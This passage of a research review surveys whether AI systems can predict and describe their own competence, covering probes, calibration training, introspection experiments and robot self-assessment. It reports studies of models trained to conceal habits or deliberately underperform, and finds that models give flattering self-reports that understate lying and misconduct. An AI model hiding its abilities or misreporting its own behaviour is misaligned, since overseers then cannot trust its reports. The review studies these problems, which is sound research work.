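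A model's success is harder to predict with a probe when the model reasons more. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested gpt-oss-20b on mathematics at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's success rate rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe recovered most of that loss in AUROC. Even so, activations recorded before the model reasons can't contain the result of that reasoning.

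Lugoloobi and colleagues also had data on how hard school students found the same mathematics problems. Probes of the model's activations predicted the students' difficulty better than the model's own success rate. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in rank, the probes scored 0.83 or better for the students' difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Consistent with this, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) presents evidence that different models judge their own ability through a shared mechanism.

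High probe scores on programming tasks need the same scrutiny. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a probe, compared with 0.66 for a forecast from prompt length, which is a weak baseline. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' programming tests, a classifier based only on which words a task contained reached 0.86 for one small model, while the probe reached 0.91.

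*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the term "readout failure" for the gap between probe results and the confidence a model states. In its small-model examples, the models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. That diagnosis fits small models well. In a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the activations contained the information in the stated confidence and more, but predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. If that model had reported its internal confidence more faithfully, users would have had little more help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

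### Training a model to forecast better

The easiest remedy is to relabel the estimates using past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex's after-the-fact estimates, Kaddour and colleagues found that relabelling cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate at that level of confidence, from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug hunt reduced it only to 0.30. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the relabelled estimates must stay close to 35% for most tasks, so they give a user little information beyond the model's average success rate, which is already available from the test results.

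Training can improve the ranking as well. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its chance of finishing a task at every step. The main reward for a stated chance *c* was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest when the stated chance equals the true chance. If the true chance is 0.5, stating 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.75, while stating 0.8 gives 0.66.

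On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of that gain is trivial, because longer attempts are more likely to fail. In two of the three environments, a forecast based on the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. When the agent trained on its own live attempts at household tasks in a text-based game, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising which tasks will fail is more useful for a capability description, because the user wants to know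 about a task before the agent attempts it.

Another approach is to train the model to state the confidence that a probe can already read from its activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tries this with reasoning models on factual questions. Its probe beat the models' stated confidence in all 24 comparisons, with a calibration error 5 to 38 times lower. The probe reads the activations after the model finishes reasoning and before it writes its answer, which is too late to help a user decide whether to hand over the task.

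Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment, so the results do not show whether the skill carries over to new kinds of task. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this with ten small models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Before training, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04. After training on some topics, the correlation on other topics from the same collections was 0.73. However, the trained version gave its forecast through a probe and could no longer answer the questions itself.

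That looks like a general skill, but on questions far from the training material, the forecasts instead followed how consistently the model would choose the same option. Consistency is usually a fair proxy for accuracy because a competent model keeps choosing the right answer, but it is misleading when a model keeps choosing a wrong one. If a model puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88 on Yax and colleagues' scale.

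The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other collections of questions. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions similar to those in the training set. On unfamiliar medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B never put its chance of being right below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, and gave high estimates for many questions it reliably got wrong. A clinic could not find those errors by asking the model again, because it would get the same wrong answer with the same confidence.

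## When a language model describes its behaviour, is the description about itself?

Users tend to ask a chatbot what it is good at, or how it would react if they argued with it. They rarely ask it to forecast its success on one task at a time, as the experiments on advance confidence did. An answer can be correct without being about the system that gave it. For example, a full tray is harder for any cafe robot to handle than a single can, so a robot could state this correctly from what people have written about robots in general. To find out whether a description is about the system itself, researchers have to compare it with a description from another source.

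### Predicting answers and naming habits

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared how well two models could predict the behaviour of one of them. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second letter of an answer or whether a number would be even. (If they had asked for the whole reply, the model could have just answered the original question.) They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model scored higher than the other when its own behaviour was being predicted, so the gap can't come from one of them being better at prediction in general.

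In a second test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction, yet its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its reply internally and then reports the feature it was asked about. That would explain why the ability disappeared with longer replies. A model asked to name the main character of a story it would write did no better than a guess at the most common answer. Models also had no advantage in predicting something that matters more to users, whether they would change their answer if someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Before the special training, the models were poor at predicting even their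 own short replies, so their success after it is little evidence about an ordinary chatbot.

*Tell Me About Yourself*, by Betley and colleagues (2025), is about habits rather than single replies. The researchers trained models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three tests from that paper with open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to smaller but certain rewards, then asked whether it preferred risk or safety. They trained another to write insecure code and asked how secure its code was. They trained a third to play a game in which it had to get the user to say a secret word, then asked it to identify the word. The models answered correctly 100% of the time about gambling, 85% about code, and 66% and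 56% for two secret words.

Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce nearly the whole effect by adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. This is consistent with training pushing the model towards "risk" in general, so that it chooses gambles and also chooses the word "risk" when asked, without using any record of its choices. The model's description would still be correct, and useful to someone who didn't know about the training. But researchers had deliberately trained these strong habits into the model, whereas a user usually wants to know about abilities that nobody planned.

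### Taking the model out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested descriptions of behaviour on a larger scale. They used six small or medium-sized models, and ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Their nine evaluations covered knowledge of school and professional subjects, giving in to pushback, demographic bias, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents.

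Each evaluation measured how often a model did something under different conditions. In the pushback evaluation, for example, each condition was a subject such as law, and the rate was the share of correct answers the model gave up when a user insisted on a wrong one. Blandfort and Pawar used fifteen methods to forecast these rates. They scored each method by the correlation between its forecasts and the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relation.

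The control questions are the most important part of the design. One version of the question asks a model in how many of 100 such situations "you" would change your answer. The control asks the same about capable AI agents in general. If a model knows something about itself, the "you" version should give better forecasts. A second control forecasts the model's behaviour from the average of the other models' answers to the "you" version. A final method uses no questions and forecasts from the other models' average measured behaviour.

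| Source of the forecast | Average correlation | Correlation for knowledge of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, after seeing its results under other conditions | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Another model that has seen the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
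| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, with the same items | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself rather than about agents in general did not. When the exact items were shown, the difference between the two questions (0.24 versus 0.28) was within the margin of error. A model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27).

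The models also had no special advantage in reading their own test results. Claude Sonnet 4, the outside reader, may have been better at reading such results, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read each other's. On average, a model predicted its own behaviour from its own results no better than it predicted the other models' behaviour from their results.

To check whether the models knew the truth and hid it, the researchers used a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. The count doesn't reveal which items apply, but comparing counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate for that item. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.00. The models' answers were also stable when repeated, so random variation doesn't explain the poor results.

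The answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict, forecasts based on the exact items correlated at 0.12 with what was left, though careful reading of the items could also produce that correlation. The larger models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', but the margin of error allows for a modest improvement.

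The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower on average than for agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the gap was 9 points. For lying under pressure, their forecasts were 34 points too low when the question was about "you" and 19 points too low when it was about agents in general. The wording seems to change the kind of answer the model gives, from an estimate of what agents do to a statement of policy ("I would not"). In a separate check that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about agents in general.

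A model's flattering answer about itself is sometimes more accurate than its answer about agents in general. In an evaluation that offered points for wrong answers, models understated how often they took the points by only 2 percentage points on average, but when asked about agents in general, they gave a figure 31 percentage points too high.

### Asking a chatbot what it is good at

The last column of the table is the most relevant to what a chatbot is good at. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects and compared forecasts with its accuracy on the 23 subjects set aside for the final test. Other models' scores predicted which subjects would be hard for a model, with a correlation of 0.83.

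Even a perfect forecaster couldn't reach 1, because 20 questions measure accuracy only roughly. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 80%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated the highest correlation that the noise allows, *c*, and compared it with the correlation *r* achieved by the average of the other models:

$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

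For instance, if *r* is 0.83 and *c* is 0.85, the share is about 0.05. The paper's estimate for this evaluation was about 0.04, which means that almost all the reliable variation between subjects is common to the models, and there is hardly anything specific to one model for it to describe. The estimate was about 0.97 for breaches of an airline's rules by a customer-service agent.

So the low correlation for self-reports about subjects is a weak test of self-knowledge. It does show that the models failed at something more basic, describing what AI models in general find hard, which would have been enough for a very good answer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.06 when they described themselves and 0.10 when they described AI agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar asked six models about one another by name, the other five all forecast Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better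 than Llama 3.3 did.

A chatbot's list of its strengths is therefore a poor guide for users, even when it sounds sensible. Other models' test scores, broken down by subject, are a much better guide to where the chatbot is likely to make mistakes. If users can only ask the chatbot, concrete questions help. Models made better forecasts when they saw the actual questions (0.43), or when they only had to choose which of two subjects they were more likely to get right (0.29).

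However, a correlation, like AUROC, does not measure how high the scores are overall. A user can infer from other models' results that law is likely to be harder than geography for this chatbot, but needs the chatbot's own results to judge whether it is good enough at law to rely on.

The result also covers only exam subjects. Other models' exam scores don't measure what a product's tools add, such as the rollback function in the Replit case.

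### What training adds

Blandfort and Pawar next tried to teach four models self-knowledge, using each model's record on a large set of yes-or-no questions about its behaviour. The models learned to predict how strongly they tended to say yes regardless of what the question meant. On types of questions not used in training, the correlation between prediction and behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

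But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to describe, so their record of it was partly out of date by the time they had learned it. Some of the apparent gain on other evaluations came from the same change. On demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41, but the correlation for forecasts from other models' behaviour also rose by 0.12, though the method hadn't changed, because Gemma had become more typical. The models' knowledge of their own strong and weak subjects didn't improve consistently. The correlation for Gemma's self-reports fell from 0.23 to 0.20, and for DeepSeek's from −0.13 to −0.28.

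They also repeated Binder and colleagues' kind of training, which again worked on single replies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply rose from 46% to 74%, but its average correlation on descriptions of its general behaviour barely moved, from 0.18 to 0.19. The two papers' findings are therefore largely compatible. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model can work out its next reply while it processes the prompt, but can't work out in the same way how often it gives in to pushback over hundreds of conversations. They did not look inside the models to test this.

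Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had more success with questions about edited prompts. These questions matter for a capability description because a system's capabilities can depend on how a request is worded. In one example, the researchers added a short misleading statement to a school arithmetic problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine runs out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models replied "no" when asked whether the edit would change their answer.

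Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better a model's self-reports were than the best fixed guess. They then trained three small open models by rewarding correct self-reports on examples from about a hundred datasets. All three improved on test examples from sources excluded from training. Training on one kind of question often improved self-reports on other kinds, though unevenly.

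Unlike Blandfort and Pawar, Zeng and colleagues had little trouble with the correct answers changing as a model trained. They usually took the answers from the model as it was before training, and updating them during training made no significant difference. They attribute this to how little the models' weights changed.

The researchers do not conclude that the models gained privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks. When they trained models to predict each other's reactions to edits, a Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an advantage for self-prediction. A model's general ability therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour. A user might get a better prediction by asking a stronger model how a weaker one will react.

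Other researchers have trained models to report habits the models acquired in earlier training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known habits in hundreds of copies of one model. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own habit. The adapter built on a 2025 method by Goel and colleagues but, unlike that method, also worked on unfamiliar habits. In one test, an investigating agent had ten guesses per model to identify the habits that other researchers had trained 56 models to conceal. It identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool.

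The adapter also produces many false alarms, because models using it tend to report habits from its training examples that they don't have themselves. One test used models that deliberately performed below their ability, so any description based on their test scores would understate what they can do. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses mentioned such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for comparable models without the habit. If one model in ten hides its abilities and these rates apply, every 1,000 responses would include 33 correct reports and about 142 false alarms, so fewer than one report in five would be correct.

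Planted habits are also an easier case than changes that developers cause by accident. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 models adapted for many purposes. They measured whether each had become more or less likely than the original model to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained adapters to report those changes, and the training generalized to new models and categories. The approach works without a list of what the developer intended, which is also an advantage for describing abilities, but Yoshida and colleagues applied it only to safety.

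### What would count as self-knowledge?

Binder and colleagues propose a strict test of introspection, which a model passes if it correctly reports a fact about itself and a stronger model with the same training data does not. Their example is "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data contained many complaints about the model's multiplication, another model trained on it could draw the same conclusion, so the statement would not be evidence of introspection.

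*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to comparisons between two different models. The models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, and those differences could let a model predict its own behaviour better than the other model can, without any introspection. Blandfort and Pawar avoid part of this problem by asking the same model about itself and about agents in general.

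Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access. The model must also represent its own internal states as such, and not merely be affected by them. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold would often be right, but it would have no representation of itself. By this standard, Binder and colleagues' models may have privileged access without introspecting, since working out a reply and reading off its second letter requires no such representation.

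Singh and colleagues also found that some earlier evidence did not establish privileged access. In one type of experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had only used an unusual prompt, so they may have detected that something was odd without identifying what had happened.

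*Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, and that this access arises in ordinary training. It also reports that the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. So even if models have this access, a chatbot's success at predicting its own behaviour on one kind of task is a weak reason to trust its account of how it behaves on another.

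A user doesn't need the system to introspect in the strong sense. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system could make accurate statements about itself by looking up a record of its past behaviour. The cafe robot could read from its log that it has picked up 700 cans in 1,000 attempts. This would require no privileged access, since the waiter could read the same log.

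## Can a system that acts be built to report its own competence?

The cafe robot's log covers only orders that the robot has already carried out. An engineer can also build in a routine that forecasts how the next order will go, using the robot's plan, its sensor readings and its past results. The engineer chooses the calculation behind this forecast and can check it, unlike a language model's stated confidence, which is predicted text.

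DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop machines that keep assessing their own performance as conditions change and report the result in a form people easily understand. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), DARPA's announcement of the programme, gives the example of a passenger who has to choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects in such conditions with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

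Four firms won contracts worth $20.9 million in total, according to the document archive StratML. One of them, BAE Systems, worked with MIT on software called MindfuL. Defence Online gave examples of the statements MindfuL would produce about an autonomous system. In one, the system has steered around obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry conditions with over 99% accuracy. In another, the system has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80% accuracy, and MindfuL recommends that a person take over.

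These statements contain most of a capability description, and the number of attempts helps the reader judge how reliable each rate is. But they were illustrations, not test results. The first release, in July 2020, did less. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* describes it as detecting environments that the system's training had not covered. A later CAML-funded paper, *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022), estimated how well a network judges the distance to obstacles in different weather and light. The programme has since ended.

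Measuring a robot's success rate separately for each kind of weather takes many attempts in each, and a robot with a new task has made none. Engineers can instead run the robot's software on the task in simulation first.

### Turning simulated runs into a phrase

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, call a system's assessment of its own competence "machine self-confidence". Their example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Before each trip, a dispatcher who doesn't know how the software works has to decide whether to send the truck.

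The same method would work for the cafe robot. Suppose it has to bring an order to a table within two minutes. Its software makes a plan and runs the plan 1,000 times in a model of the cafe, where chance decides such things as who steps into the way. Each run produces an outcome *z*, here the number of seconds to spare, which is negative if the order is late. The user sets the lowest acceptable outcome, *z*\*, which is 0 in this case. The software then compares the outcomes above the standard with those below it:

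$$I=\frac{U-L}{U+L},\qquad U=\int_{z^*}^{\infty}(z-z^*)^{\alpha}f(z)\,dz,\qquad L=\int_{-\infty}^{z^*}(z^*-z)^{\alpha}f(z)\,dz$$

Here *f* is the distribution of outcomes across the simulated runs. The score *I* goes from −1, if every run falls short, to 1, if every run beats the standard. The paper's formula also has a steepness setting, left at 1 here. The number α determines whether the size of a success or failure matters. If α is 0, *U* and *L* are the shares of runs that meet and miss the standard.

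Suppose 870 of the 1,000 simulated deliveries arrive in time. With α = 0, *U* is 0.87 and *L* is 0.13. The odds of success are then 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, and the score is 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) translated such scores into five phrases. A score of 0.74 falls in the range for "good confidence", which ends at 0.75.

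The phrase loses a lot of information. With success-or-failure outcomes, "good" covers every success rate from 62.5% to 87.5%. Its meaning also depends on the scale the designer chooses. The later paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses a different scale, on which the same 870 deliveries would earn "very good confidence". Telling a waiter "87 times in 100" would be more useful.

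Israelsen and colleagues mostly set α to 1, so that a very late order counts for more than a slightly late one. If the punctual deliveries are 10 seconds early on average and the late ones 15 seconds late, then *U* = 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 and *L* = 0.13 × 15 = 1.95, which gives a score of 0.63. If the late ones are 100 seconds late, *L* is 13 and the score drops to −0.20, although 87% of the orders still arrive in time. Weighting longer delays more heavily is useful to a cafe whose customers will forgive a short delay. But Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive score could come from either frequent small gains with a rare large loss or a rare large gain with frequent small losses.

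A low score can mean that the task is hard, even if the robot plans well. In one of the doughnut examples, the truck followed the best possible plan in 10,000 simulated runs, and the gang still caught it slightly more often than it got through. Israelsen and colleagues therefore propose four further indicators: whether the system has understood what the user wants, whether its model fits reality, whether its planner is good enough, and how well it has performed in the past. They work out only the planner indicator in similar detail.

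### When the simulator is wrong

The 87% is the success rate in the simulated cafe. Suppose that a fifth of real orders involve wet glasses, that the gripper drops all of them, and that the simulator treats every glass as dry. The true success rate is then 0.8 × 0.87, or about 70%, and the score should be 0.39 instead of 0.74. Running more simulations would only estimate the simulated rate more precisely, because every run would still treat the glasses as dry. Even if someone corrected the simulator, the waiter would see no difference, because both scores are reported as "good confidence".

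The planner and the simulator are likely to have the same gaps, because an engineer who didn't think of wet glasses when building one probably didn't when building the other. *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) uses a neural network to forecast what an agent will do, then calculates the probabilities of different outcomes from the forecasts. Engineers don't have to build this simulator by hand, but if the network learns from the same experience as the robot, it will have the same gaps.

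A partial remedy is to have the robot check the simulator's predictions while it works. The robot that Conlon and colleagues tested in 2024 compared its position once a second with the position that its simulator had predicted for that moment. If the prediction is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the "surprise index" of an observed position *x* is

$$SI=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|x-\mu|}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

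where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The index is 1 when the robot is exactly where the simulator put it and close to 0 when the simulator had treated its position as nearly impossible. The robot calculates the index for each of its three coordinates and uses the lowest. If that falls below a threshold, the robot runs new simulations from its current position and updates its report.

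The researchers ran 20 trials of each situation in simulation and 20 with a real wheeled robot. For the real robot, the rough ground was sandbags and the obstacle was a cardboard box. The table shows the average index over a run.

| Situation | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground that the simulator included | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the simulator | 0.16 | 0.60 |
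| Blocked path missing from the simulator | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The detector clearly responds to gaps in the simulator, though much less sharply on the real robot. But a buyer can't tell from these averages how often the detector would miss a change or raise a false alarm.

If the predicted spread is right, the index falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks, and each of these is a false alarm. At one check a second, each coordinate would cause about three false alarms a minute. These would waste a lot of time, because a new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average, compared with three milliseconds for a check. When the researchers compared thresholds, they set a minimum predicted spread of one metre, which makes false alarms rarer but the detector less sensitive. With a spread of one metre, a robot 15 centimetres off course scores 0.88, and it has to be about two metres off to score 0.05.

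The detector also monitors only what its designers chose. A slipping wet glass wouldn't change the robot's position, so the index would stay high. Even after an alarm, the new forecast is only as good as the corrected simulator. The test robot could add the box to its simulator because the researchers had put a marker on the box that the robot's camera could read. In ten demonstration runs, the robot stopped at the box and reported "very bad confidence", a supervisor steered it around, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished the trip. The supervisor was the paper's lead author, so the runs don't show how an ordinary user would cope.

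Another approach is to write down the assumptions behind the robot's design and test during the task whether they still hold. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated robot depends on a huge number of assumptions and that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, instead train a second model to correct the robot's forecasts. In a simulated navigation task and a task with a real robot arm, the corrected forecasts separated successes from failures very well, even when the original forecasts did much worse, an improvement that relabelling alone could not have produced.

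### Robots that ask for help

Some robots use a language model to choose their next action from a plain-language instruction. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) is an early work on such planners, and *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to teams of robots. The language model scores each possible action as an answer to a multiple-choice question. The robot keeps every action that the scores leave plausible, acts if there is only one, and otherwise asks a person or another robot for help.

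Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which actions count as plausible. Suppose people have marked the correct action in 99 earlier situations. The engineer takes the score the language model gave the correct action in each one and sets the cut-off at the 90th highest. In a new situation, the robot lists every action that scores at or above the cut-off. If the new situation is of the same kind as the earlier ones, the correct action has at least a 90% chance of being on the list. This holds even if the model is badly overconfident. A poor model leaves more actions on the list, so the robot asks for help more often.

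For example, a waiter tells the robot to take "the drink" to table four when a cola and a water are on the counter. If both actions clear the cut-off, the robot asks which drink the waiter means. This is practical because the waiter learns of the robot's uncertainty when a short answer can resolve it.

The 2024 paper guarantees the user's chosen success rate only if the robot carries out each action successfully, so a robot could pick the right glass 90% of the time and still drop it. The 90% is also an average over situations, so the rate could be 95% for nine-tenths of the orders and 45% for the rest. If the cafe changes its menu, the 99 earlier situations may no longer be a guide to the new ones.

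### How people use a robot's report

In their 2022 experiment, Conlon and colleagues had 155 people try to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive itself, or give up. They started each task with five bonus points. They lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for each move by hand, so 30 such moves lost them as many points as giving up.

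Every participant did some tasks without a report. In the other tasks, the robot used one of five phrases to say how confident it was. For some participants the phrase was based on 100 simulated runs on the same map, and for the rest the researchers picked it at random.

Teams with a calculated report failed significantly less often than teams without one, apparently in part because people gave up on more tasks. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its test statistic (19.8, over 904 tasks) gives about 0.15. How well the robot drove mattered more, with an effect size of 0.35. The reports didn't significantly raise participants' trust in the robot, but an accurate report of low confidence should make people rely on the robot less, so this isn't a failure.

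The researchers also found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. People let the robot drive more when it reported good confidence and took over when it reported bad confidence. So a robot with a poor simulator could lead people into the failures the reports are meant to prevent.

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people understand information about the performance of robots that run on large general-purpose models. Owners of such robots will ask for tasks that nobody has tested. The 101 people in the analysis each judged 16 kitchen tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. Before watching a video of each attempt, they saw some combination of four kinds of information: the robot's estimate of its success rate, its estimate of how it might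 fail, the real success rate on a similar task, and a real failure from that similar task.

Only the robot's estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when they had it. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average and the researchers chose successful or failed videos in line with the real rates. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure. However, the estimates shown to participants were actually real test results for the same task, and a robot's own forecasts would probably have been less accurate.

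Most participants also found descriptions of failures useful, although these did not make them more comfortable with the robot. When Sheidlower and colleagues showed 14 other people a real robot arm putting soup cans on a shelf, some asked about the consequences of a failure. One worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. Users can't learn the consequences from a success rate of 87%, but they could from a simulation that recorded where the cans fell.

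## Can a description be learned by testing the system from outside?

Building a self-assessment into a robot requires access to its software. A buyer or regulator usually has no such access, but can still give the robot orders and watch what happens. Siddharth Srivastava's research group at Arizona State University has developed several methods that choose the orders automatically and turn the results into a capability description, like the cafe robot's for "pick-item".

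The methods need a list of predicates, a small program to evaluate each one, a system that accepts instructions, and a simulator in which the system can carry them out. The system doesn't have to know the predicates. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) compares the process to a customer asking a delivery worker about carrying refrigerated food in an ordinary bag. Most robots can't answer such a question, but they can carry out a sequence of instructions in a simulator, and the result serves as the answer.

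### One condition at a time

Trying every possible description is impractical even for a simple robot. A command may require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or work either way. It may then make the predicate true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because a command can't make a predicate true if it already had to be true, or false if it already had to be false. That leaves seven options for each pair of command and predicate. Two commands and five predicates make ten pairs, so there are 7¹⁰ possible descriptions, or about 282 million.

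Verma and colleagues' method settles one small question at a time, such as whether "pick-item" needs the arm to be empty. Two commands and five predicates raise 20 such questions, ten about conditions and ten about effects. Each question has three possible answers, and a good test rules out at least one, so 40 good tests are enough to search 282 million possible descriptions. Ruling out an answer also rules out every description that contains it.

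The three hypotheses about the arm are that it must be empty, that it must not be empty, and that its state makes no difference. Suppose for now that a pick-up always works when its conditions hold. The tester starts from a situation where the command works, with the robot and a can at the counter and the battery charged, and then changes the state of the arm.

| Test | If the arm must be empty | If the arm must not be empty | If it makes no difference | What the robot does |
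|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the pick-up with an empty arm | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| Order the pick-up while the robot holds a plate | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The test with an empty arm rules out "must not be empty", and the test with the plate rules out "makes no difference". The tester adds "the arm is empty" to the conditions and moves to the next predicate. The tester learns effects the same way. After a successful pick-up the arm is no longer empty, which rules out the hypotheses that the arm becomes empty or stays as it was.

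The other conditions must still hold in the test with the plate. If the battery had gone flat, the robot would have failed whether or not it needed an empty arm. But a tester can't always change just one variable. For example, if the arm is no longer empty, it must also be holding something. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) calls this kind of change a "soft" intervention, and a change to a single variable a "hard" one.

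They also explain why chosen tests are better than records of everyday use. If a delivery robot has only delivered blue crates, a program that learns from its records may infer that a crate has to be blue. A tester can check this by ordering the robot to deliver a red one. The cafe's log has the same weakness. If the staff never order a pick-up while the robot's arm is full, the log cannot show whether the arm must be empty, however much data it contains.

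### How a planner finds the tests

Verma and colleagues use a planning program to find tests like the one with the plate. The program keeps two imaginary copies of the cafe that start in the same state, but a pick-up requires an empty arm in only one of them. It then looks for a sequence of orders that leaves the copies in different states, or that includes an order possible in only one of them. If the description already records that a pick-up fills the arm, the program can find "pick up the plate, then pick up the can". The second order is possible only in the copy where the arm doesn't have to be empty, so the tester gives the real agent the same two orders and sees which copy it matches.

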